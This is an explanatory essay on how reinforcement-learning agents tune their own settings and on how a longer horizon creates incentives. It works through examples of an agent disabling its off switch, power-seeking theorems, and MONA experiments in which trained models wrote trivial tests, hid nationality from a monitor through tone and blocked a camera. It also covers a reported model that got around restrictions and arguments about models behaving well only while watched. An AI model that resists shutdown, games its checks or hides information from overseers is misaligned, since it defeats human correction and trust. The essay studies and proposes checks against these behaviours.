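The agents used for comparison were not strong, however. A grid search gave the softmax agent a β of 0.25. With five arms whose values are about 1.7 apart, a typical spacing for this task, it picks the best arm only 39% of the time, however long it has to learn. The search gave Discounted-UCB the longest memory available, about 10,000 steps, although a context lasted 1,250 steps on average. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting α and β can beat leaving them fixed, but not that these formulas are better than other ways of adjusting them.

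The formula for β also makes the agent's choices depend on the scale of the rewards. Because E is a variance, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies E by 100 and divides β by 100, while the gap between two values grows only tenfold. Before the switch in the example, the agent would then pick the better action 73% of the time instead of almost always. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would remove this dependence.

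The agent can also miss a change. At β = 10, it tries an action worth 1 less than its favourite only about once in 22,000 choices, so if that action improves while the favourite pays the same as before, the agent will probably not notice. This was unlikely in the bandit because a switch redrew the payoffs of all the arms.

Another problem is that α and β interfere with each other, because both depend on E. In a simulation with two arms, Lee and colleagues added a constant to the temperature, 1/β, around each switch to imitate extra tonic noradrenaline. The agent's choices became more random, but it did not always learn faster, because exploring reduced its uncertainty sooner and so lowered α. When they held α constant, the extra exploration sped up learning.

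The agent has no rule for adjusting γ, because Lee and colleagues left out serotonin, which has no agreed signal to measure. This gap didn't affect the bandit results, since an arm's payoff doesn't depend on earlier choices and γ therefore makes no difference. Lee and colleagues also outlined a version for deep networks and a maze of locked rooms to test it in, but reported no results for it.

### Keeping the changes that pay

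*Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs no theory of what each setting should track. The agent adds a small random amount to a setting, keeps it there for a while, and compares two running averages of reward, one over the recent past and one over a longer period. It then moves the setting's base value by

μ × (recent average − long-run average) × perturbation

where μ is a step size. If the agent raised the setting and reward went up, the base value rises. If reward went down, the base value falls.

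For example, suppose the agent stores γ as the logarithm of the effective horizon, which keeps γ between 0 and 1. The base horizon is 10 steps, and a perturbation of +0.5 to the logarithm gives a horizon of 16.5 steps. If the recent average reward is 1.2, the long-run average is 1.0 and μ is 1, the base logarithm rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This lengthens the base horizon to 11.1 steps and raises γ from 0.900 to 0.910.

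Schweighofer and Doya tested the method on a simulated version of a button task like Tanaka's and on a continuous control problem. They report that the method found suitable values for α, β and γ and adjusted them when the environment changed. They also suggest that the phasic and tonic parts of dopamine activity could carry the two signals the method needs, which would give dopamine a role in setting the other three quantities in Doya's table.

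The method needs almost no computation, but it can be very slow. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and each perturbation lasts 100 steps, so the average reward over one trial has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a better setting adds 0.01 per step, the agent needs about 100 trials, or 10,000 steps, before the accumulated benefit is as large as the accumulated noise. Perturbing three settings at once adds more noise, because the effects of each are partly attributed to the others. Reward also tends to rise as the agent learns, and the method attributes that rise to whatever perturbation is in place at the time.

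Running many agents in parallel reduces these problems. In *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017), agents with different settings learn side by side, and the ones that do best at the overall task continue. Each agent maximises discounted reward, but the agents compete on the real goal of the task, so an agent can't win merely because its γ makes its own objective easier. The method needs extra computation to train the agents that lose.

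### Choosing among ready-made policies

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives an agent 32 policies to choose from, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a bonus for novelty. (The paper calls this weight β, but it is not an inverse temperature.) One network learns all the policies together. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999 and the weights from 0 to 0.3. The policies with the largest weights have the lowest discount factors, because novelty is rewarded often, while the game's rewards may be rare.

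The meta-controller is a bandit algorithm. At the start of each game it picks one of the 32 policies, uses it for the whole game and records the final score, undiscounted and without the novelty bonus. During training, half of its picks are random. For the rest, it adds each policy's average score over the last 160 games to a bonus that favors policies tried only a few times in that period, and picks the policy with the highest total. It ignores older scores because the network was less skilled when it earned them.

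Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass it on the last, *Skiing*. That is about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second.

*Skiing* is hard because the player receives the whole reward at the end of the run, including a five-second penalty for every missed gate. If a gate comes 1,000 actions before the end, its penalty keeps 5% of its weight at γ = 0.997, a common setting for this family of agents, and 90% at γ = 0.9999. The agent with the bandit scored −4,279, slightly better than the human score (−4,337). An otherwise similar agent without the bandit scored −19,818, worse than random play (−17,098).

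Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested R2D2, the agent they built on, with γ fixed at 0.9999. It averaged −4,596 on *Skiing*, close to the human score, but learning was very unstable across the full set of games. When they instead let a bandit choose R2D2's discount factor for each game, without any novelty bonus, the number of games above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54, and the median score rose from 1,458% to 2,358% of the human level.

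The bandit also found useful schedules, which differed so much between games that no single one would have suited them all. In several games, including *Beam Rider* and *Gravitar*, it first chose exploratory policies with short horizons, then moved to longer horizons and less exploration. In *Skiing* it settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn, and in *Hero* it mostly chose exploratory policies with short horizons throughout.

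The bandit can choose only policies on the menu, and none of Agent57's policies combines its largest novelty bonus with its longest horizon. The bandit also needs many comparable episodes and can't change a setting halfway through one, so it would be of little use to an agent that has one long task or whose environment changes during the task. Agent57 also performed worse in easier games, as its median score of 1,933% was lower than that of R2D2 with a bandit.

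### Calculating which way to move a setting

An agent can estimate the effect of a different γ without trying it. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018), the agent updates itself on one batch of experience and then measures its performance on another. Because the update formula contains γ, the agent can calculate how a slightly higher γ would have changed its performance on the second batch. It then moves γ in the direction that improves performance. The derivative used in this calculation is called a meta-gradient.

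In the example from the introduction, a state's value rises from 2 to 2.35 at γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The next state is worth 5, so each increase of 0.01 in γ would have raised the new estimate by 0.1 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.005, a slope of 0.5. If the agent returns to the first state and collects a return of 4.35, the estimate of 2.35 was 2 too low, and a higher γ would have reduced the error. If the outer objective is the squared error and the step size for γ is 0.001, γ rises by 0.001 × 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.002, to 0.902.

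The designer fixes the discount factor, γ′, used to compute the return on the second batch. If the agent could lower γ′ too, it could make the task trivial by setting γ′ to 0 and predicting only the next reward. The designer therefore still has to decide how far ahead rewards should count, but the agent can learn with a different γ if that gives better results as measured with γ′.

On the 57 Atari games, adapting γ raised the median score from 144% to 233% of the human level when both γ′ and the original fixed γ were 0.99. Much of that gain was available without adaptation, since raising the fixed γ to 0.995 by hand brought the median to 212%. With γ′ also at 0.995, adapting γ increased the median to 268%, and adapting the length of the eligibility trace as well increased it to 293%. Adapting γ helped less when the games started as they had in training, raising the median from 257% to 276%.

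Changing γ also makes the agent's value estimates out of date, since they predict returns at the old γ. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the network the current γ as an input. Without that input, adapting γ lowered the median to 183%, compared with 212% for a fixed γ. The method needs no extra game frames, because each batch can be used for both learning and testing, but it does need more computation and several new settings, including the step size for γ, which the researchers chose using six of the games.

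### Learning the learning rule

In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, developers train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many related tasks. At each step, the network receives its last action and reward as input. The developers then freeze its weights, but the network can still improve at a new task because its memory records which actions have led to reward. Slow learning in the weights has produced a fast learning process in the network's activity, and this process has no α or β for a controller to adjust.

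Jane Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain works this way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly on its own. In one of their simulations, a network with frozen weights learned faster when the odds changed often than when they were stable, as people do, although nobody had given it a rule for adjusting its learning rate.

Such a network may not learn every useful strategy. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* compared many network designs with people on four-armed bandits whose payoffs kept drifting. The best network matched human performance, but only the people favoured options they were uncertain about. The method also needs related training tasks, and the network may fail on tasks unlike them. If it does, the designer has no explicit α or β to inspect.

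*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that learns the update rule itself. A neural network called the meta-network takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. At first these targets are random. A large population of agents learns from them in many environments, and meta-gradients change the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward. Developers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. Some of the agents' predictions have no meaning assigned in advance. The researchers found that, after training, these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy would be.

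*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier system that learned rules in simple environments, and those rules also worked on Atari games. DiscoRL did this on a much larger scale. Its first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games and worked in two other sets of environments. Adding those environments to the training produced Disco103, which the researchers tested on three further games, including *NetHack*. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

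Discovery takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Gaspard repeated the procedure with only about 616 GPU-hours, using 16 small games generated by random neural networks, and compared the result with Disco103 and with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. The table gives average scores for five new agents per method after 4 million steps.

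| Task | DQN | Disco103 | Small-budget rule | Untrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 | −499 |
| Lunar Lander | 188 | 94 | 47 | −185 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 | 150 |
| Q*bert | 409 | 874 | 282 | 161 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 | 75 |

Discovery clearly helped, since even the small-budget rule beat the untrained one on every task. But DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. Disco103 was developed for a different setting. Gaspard used small networks that took the game's memory as input, while DiscoRL's published Atari tests used large networks that took the screen as input and trained for 200 million steps. For a small agent with a short training run, an old algorithm with ordinary settings may still be the better choice.

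A learned rule can at least reduce tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested nine combinations of learning rate and entropy setting for the learned rule Disco103 and for MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for groups of agents. On two tasks, the best combination improved Disco103's score by only 0.001 and 0.016 over its defaults, compared with 0.062 and 0.121 for MAPPO. The estimates are noisy, and only MAPPO's gain of 0.062 was clearly above zero.

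The Disco103 rule keeps a memory of the agent's learning so far. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested the rule on a simple catching game. Agents performed well with all rewards multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but the range shrank to between 1 and 1,000 when Luo kept erasing the memory. The rule thus handles much of the reward-scale problem that makes a fixed β or entropy bonus awkward.

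Disco103 was less impressive at adapting to change. When Luo reversed the effects of the actions, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN if DQN was still learning from a large store of old experience, but slightly worse if both had stores of the same size. Clearing DQN's store at the switch increased DQN's lead. A designer whose agent adapts slowly should therefore check how much old data it is replaying before replacing its learning rule. Disco103 was no better than DQN at deep exploration either. In a task that rewards only a long sequence of correct choices, most runs succeeded up to a depth of 12, the same limit as for DQN and another standard algorithm.

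It is also hard to find out why a learned rule fails. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compared several ways of finding such rules. Symbolic formulas are easier for people to read than neural networks, but the study found that the symbolic approach does not scale well to rules with memory or many inputs.

### How far ahead the outer objective looks

A meta-controller that evaluates settings by their results can measure those results only for a limited time, so it can favour settings that do well within that time over settings that are better in the long run.

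| Method | What counts as success | When measurement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | Recent reward above the long-run average | When the recent average has forgotten the perturbation |
| Agent57's bandit | Total score in a game | At the end of the game |
| Meta-gradient on γ | Return on another batch, discounted by γ′ | After one update, with rewards fading over 1/(1−γ′) steps |
| Recurrent network | Reward in a training episode | At the end of that episode |
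| DiscoRL | Reward of the agents it trains | After the updates that the gradient covers |

The meta-gradient has two horizons. The discount factor γ′ determines how far ahead rewards count after an update. A second parameter determines how many later updates count as consequences of the current setting, and Xu and colleagues set it in their Atari experiments so that only the immediate update counted. With γ′ = 0.995, the meta-gradient therefore covered rewards about 200 game steps ahead but the effect of only one update, and raising γ′ would not have added more updates.

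Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* how serious this can be for the learning rate. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x²/2 + y²/200, which is lowest when both weights are 0. The weight x starts at 0, but its gradient contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, while y starts at 10 and has an exact gradient. A learning rate of 0.01 gives the lowest expected loss after one step, because a higher rate would add more to the loss from x than it removes from the loss from y. After 1,000 steps at that rate, the average loss is still 0.41, compared with 0.06 at a rate of 0.18.

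In experiments with real networks, Wu and colleagues found that automatic tuning produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even with a lookahead of 100 steps. A longer lookahead takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to run every additional update and usually differentiate through it.

This bias may affect other settings less. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that researchers have seen it mainly in settings like the learning rate, which affect how fast training approaches its end point but not where that point is. The discount factor γ changes the end point, so a short outer objective might still move γ in the right direction. But raising γ can make an agent perform worse until it has relearned its values, and a controller that stops measuring before then will reject the change.

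Exploration is probably more vulnerable, because it reduces reward immediately and its benefit may come many updates later. A controller that looks one update ahead will tend to reduce randomness even when the agent has not yet found the best action. Agent57 partly avoids this by leaving the novelty bonus out of the score and choosing a policy at random half the time, so a policy that does badly early on can still be chosen later.

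The formulas in Lee and colleagues' agent have no outer objective, so they can't develop this bias. But the agent also has no way to correct the formulas if they are wrong for the task, as when a change in reward scale makes it too random.

A designer can test for short-sightedness by training a few agents to the end with fixed settings. If one of them falls behind the meta-controlled agent early but finishes ahead, the outer objective's horizon is probably too short. The designer would have to compare the agents both early and at the end to see this pattern, because the early results alone would favour the wrong one.

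## Checking what a longer horizon does to an agent's goals

A controller that raises γ because scores improve may also change what the agent does on the way to its reward. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step, or take a 10-step detour that earns nothing but gains a resource, and then earn 2 per step. Its return is 1/(1−γ) without the detour and 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ) with it, so the detour is worthwhile if 2γ¹⁰ > 1, or γ > 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 skips the detour and an agent with γ = 0.95 takes it, although both have the same reward function.

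The earlier formula for when an agent will wait for a larger reward also applies to detours that permanently raise its income, with incomes in place of single rewards. A 10-step detour that raises income by 10% is worth taking only if γ is above 0.991. Any permanent gain justifies a detour of any finite length if γ is close enough to 1.

Protection from interruption can be a resource too. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step of work, its operators have a 1% chance per step of switching it off for good, and it could disable the switch by taking 10 steps away from its work. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 9.2 for continuing to work and 3.2 for disabling the switch. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 50 and 82. Disabling the switch becomes the better option above about γ = 0.976, even though the switch isn't part of the reward function. The agent must know about the switch,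 from experience or from a model it plans with, and many agents never will.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common such incentives are across all possible reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the state under the best policy for a reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 0.67, the average of the larger of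 two such numbers.

Power depends on γ because good options may be far away. A state that offers an immediate choice between two permanent places has a power of 0.67 at any γ. A state at the start of a ten-step corridor that leads to nine such places has a power of 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰, which is 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 0.86 at γ = 0.99, so only a far-sighted agent gains power by choosing the corridor over the first state.

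Turner and colleagues say that one action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for any reward function, it is the best choice under at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states. They prove that, for every γ, this holds if the futures the action opens up include a relabelled copy of the futures the alternative opens up, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures another way. Few realistic environments meet that condition exactly. Their second main result covers γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward. Only the places where the agent can end up matter in this case, so the condition is easier to meet. Most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single end point and staying on usually leaves many.

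An agent has a choice between two actions. One shuts it down, and the other leads through an entrance to 999 places where it can stay. With random rewards as before, the chance that shutdown is the best choice is (1−γ)/2 + γ/1000, which falls from 1/2 at γ = 0 toward 1/1000 as γ approaches 1.

| γ | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next two states, so the 999 places behind the entrance make no difference.

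Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also show that gaining power can be suboptimal. In one small environment, the action that led to more power (0.75 against 0.67) was optimal for only a third of reward functions. Their results concern optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxed that last assumption, showing that a decision procedure need not be optimal for the tendency to appear, as long as changing its target can redirect it towards many different outcomes. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies that caution to these theorems as well.

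### Objections to the theorems, and replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and being well placed to reach one's goals, which is far from seizing control. An agent could use that kind of power to save the whales. Thorstad also notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he has other values.

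This is a fair objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorem. However, a longer horizon can weaken the restraint that other values provide. In the switch example, a one-off penalty of about 32 is enough to stop an agent with γ = 0.99 from disabling the switch. At γ = 0.999, the penalty has to be about 804 because the gain from staying on extends over many more steps. Raising γ without changing the penalties therefore makes them smaller relative to that gain.

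In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either real agents would go, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or they wouldn't, because they would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, including behaviour around shutdown, because it depends on how the modeller divides up the world. The objection undermines using the count to predict behaviour, but it doesn't affect the calculation for the off switch, which uses one known reward function and involves no counting.

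Thorstad also objects that a trained agent has particular goals, and that shuffled versions of those goals need not be likely results of training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit don't make him more likely to commit one. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) had already offered a partial answer by considering only goals that fit the rewards the agent received in training. If training never included a choice about shutdown, goals that would lead the agent to accept shutdown may fit as well as goals that would lead it to avoid shutdown, and most of the goals that fit would lead it to avoid shutdown. But this assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, and that every goal that fits is equally likely. Thorstad argues that training on broad data may make some of them far more likely than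 others.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He drops the discounted rewards and lets an agent have any ranking of final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options. Different options may suit different goals, so knowing that agents seek power often doesn't tell us which option they will choose. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have little reason to prefer another option, whatever its goal.

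The theorems give designers a reason to look for incentives to stay switched on and keep options open, especially at high γ, but they can't be used to predict how likely a particular trained agent is to act on those incentives.

### Training that ignores later rewards

If later rewards create unwanted detours, a designer can stop training on them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the discounted return. MONA replaces this target with

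r₁ + approval

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made before the consequences are known. The target leaves out later rewards, so this is myopic training with γ = 0, and any foresight has to come from the overseer. In the detour example, the first step towards the resource earns 0 and working earns 1, so a MONA agent sets off only if the overseer's approval for the detour exceeds its approval for working by more than 1.

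The group compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback within each. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less training reward but wrote better code. The group had prompted the model to be a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and this may have affected what it explored.

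In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The environment was built so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the information on through its tone. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, it described an income barely above expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and was about as good as is possible without information about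 nationality.

In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. This suggests that the monitor mattered less than it seemed. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Blocking the camera required a detour, and agents became more likely to do it as the researchers increased the number of steps over which training counted rewards. The fully myopic agent didn't block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the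 task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did well without cheating at some horizon.

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, the group based approval on the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy responded to them too. Expert forecasts could fail in the same way. If traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality, they will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve a trick it doesn't understand. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

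MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still mostly detect and fix.

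According to the MONA paper, the method doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step reward hacking. It removes the incentive that training would otherwise provide, but the agent may have other reasons to hack the reward. It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

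### The training horizon and the model's own horizon

A MONA agent can carry out a long plan even though it was trained with γ = 0. "Horizon" can refer to at least three different things, though people often treat it as one number.

| Horizon | What sets it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor in training | The designer | How much later rewards count when training adjusts an action |
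| Length of training episodes | The task and limits on tokens, turns or time | The last reward that can count at all |
| Horizon of the trained model's goals | Everything the model has learned | Which consequences affect what the model does |

In the detour example, the discount factor and episode length separately affect whether the detour is worthwhile. If γ = 1, it is worthwhile only in episodes longer than 20 steps. At γ = 0.95 the episode must last at least 32 steps, and at γ = 0.9 no episode is long enough. Moving from 15-step to 50-step tasks therefore makes the detour worthwhile even if γ stays at 1.

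Both settings describe what training rewards, which may differ from what the model ends up pursuing. A model trained with a low γ can still be far-sighted. Before reinforcement learning starts, language models learn from human text, which is full of people making and following plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. The immediate reward may also favour foresight, as MONA's approval does by design, and a model that learns to take far-sighted steps for approval may keep taking them when no one is giving approval.

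Training also responds to what a model does, regardless of its reasons. Imagine two models that give the same good answers, one because it cares only about the present answer and the other because it wants to be deployed so that it can pursue something else. Every answer scores well immediately, so even with γ = 0 the reward doesn't favour the first model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that models with broad, unwanted goals would behave well for as long as they expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and might act differently once they detected that training was over. This is an argument about future systems rather than an observation, but it shows why a low γ doesn't prove that a model's goals are short-sighted.

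A high γ doesn't prove that an agent has far-sighted goals. If no training task rewards a detour, the agent may learn a habit that works in those tasks and never plan beyond it.

### How language models weigh the future

Researchers can measure the horizon a language model expresses by asking it to choose between money now and money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount at which the model was indifferent between the two.

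GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024. If a model values $1,000 now the same as $2,000 in 12 months, the equivalent amount in 60 months would be $32,000 under exponential discounting, because the amount doubles every year, but only $6,000 under hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, though the researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

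Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't establish that by itself, since it can start steeply enough to make a model very impatient. People often discount hyperbolically too, so the models may be reproducing a pattern in human writing. Either way, a γ applied to each token can't explain a preference about months, which is good evidence that the horizon a model expresses is separate from the one used in its training.

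These are answers to questions about hypothetical money, and a model may act differently when it has a task to finish. The study did find some connection between answers and choices, since the largest models picked the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time on open-ended questions. Larger models generally disfavoured outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, with some exceptions, but most models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave it non-coercive power.

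### A model that kept trying

Behaviour on long tasks is better evidence of an agent's goals than its stated preferences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes got around the restriction to finish its task. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome that the user would not have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these problems, so the company paused access to the model.

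OpenAI's account doesn't establish that long training gave the model longer-term goals, because it doesn't report γ or compare versions of the model that differ only in training horizon. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer, so it can be hard to tell whether a model that breaks a restriction has forgotten it or decided to override it.

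Longer runs also provide more chances for something to go wrong. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being one the user would object to, a run of 20 actions has a 2% chance of including at least one such action, and a run of 2,000 has an 86% chance, even though the model's goals are the same in both.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This episode is a reason for caution about Farquhar and colleagues' advice to rely on detection first, because detection designed for short tasks may not work on long ones.

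### Checks before and after lengthening a horizon

Before raising γ or lengthening episodes, a designer can list the resources within the agent's reach, such as money, computing power, access rights and freedom from interruption. They can then estimate how many steps each one takes to get and how much reward it would add, and calculate whether pursuing it becomes worthwhile at the new setting. If it does, the penalties and permissions meant to stop the agent from acquiring it need another look. Saving the old version and its results on the longer tasks also gives the designer a baseline for judging the new one.

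Evaluations have to be as long as the tasks the agent will face in use, because a test that ends after 15 steps can't reveal a detour whose reward comes after 20.

After the change, the designer can measure the agent's horizon by offering it harmless detours of different lengths. An agent that follows its training objective should accept a detour that doubles its income if the detour takes at most 6 steps at γ = 0.9, or at most 68 at γ = 0.99. If an agent trained at γ = 0.9 regularly accepts 50-step detours, its foresight comes from something other than γ, perhaps approval in the reward or earlier training. Testing several lengths matters because, as in Samiei and colleagues' example, a choice can change and then change back as γ rises.

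Some of the detours should let the agent evade oversight, for example by delaying a shutdown or avoiding a check in a simulated task. If the agent takes one, the designer can repeat the test and restate the restriction just before the choice. If the agent then complies, it had probably lost track of the instruction, and better memory may fix the problem. If it still takes the detour, the designer should examine the reward and what the agent expects to gain. The designer needs a separate test to find out whether the agent is trying to please its grader.

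The designer should measure the rate of unwanted actions per action as well as per run, so that the agent's intentions don't seem worse just because its runs are longer. The designer should also compare the training reward with a measure that the agent can't influence, like the separate tests in the programming task. If the training reward rises after the change while the other measure falls, the longer horizon has probably led the agent to learn to cheat over several steps. In that case the designer can shorten the horizon again, or keep the long tasks and replace the later rewards with an overseer's approval. Even if all these results look good, OpenAI's experience suggests releasing the agent to a few users first, with someone who reviews whole runs and can stop them.

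## Checking whether training produces reward-seeking

An agent that takes a detour to a higher score may only have learned that the detour leads to one. Or it may be acting on a belief about what its grader (the process that scores its behaviour) rewards. Both kinds of agent get the same score, so the designer needs a test on which they would behave differently.

### Learning from reward, exploiting it and seeking it

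All reinforcement-learning agents learn from reward, and some also exploit a faulty reward by earning it through actions their designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and chooses its actions according to what it thinks that grader will reward. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives four cases to show that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately.

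| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | A model solves a coding task as asked | A boat in a racing game circles to hit targets for points and never finishes |
| Acts on beliefs about reward | A model doesn't hard-code the test answers because a grader might catch it | A model hard-codes the test answers because it expects a higher score |

The two models in the middle column can write identical code, but the one that behaves well because a grader might catch it may stop behaving well when it believes no grader is checking.

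The equations for learning from the reward prediction error δ, which dopamine seems to carry, don't imply that a trained agent wants reward or δ itself. The error changes the agent's estimates or policy, and those determine what it does. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

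A trained agent doesn't pursue δ either. It keeps collecting a reward it predicts perfectly, even though δ is then zero, whereas an agent pursuing δ would look for rewards better than it predicted. The monkeys in the juice experiments likewise kept reaching for the lever after their dopamine neurons had stopped responding to the juice.

Rats will repeatedly press a bar that stimulates their dopamine pathways, but this doesn't necessarily show that they are pursuing the stimulation. If the stimulation imitates a positive prediction error, it strengthens whatever the rat has just done, whether or not the rat knows why. To distinguish habit from the pursuit of reward, an experimenter has to change what the learner believes about the reward without letting it experience the change. This is possible with a language model, but not with a simple table of values, which contains no beliefs about graders.

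### How the grader gap works

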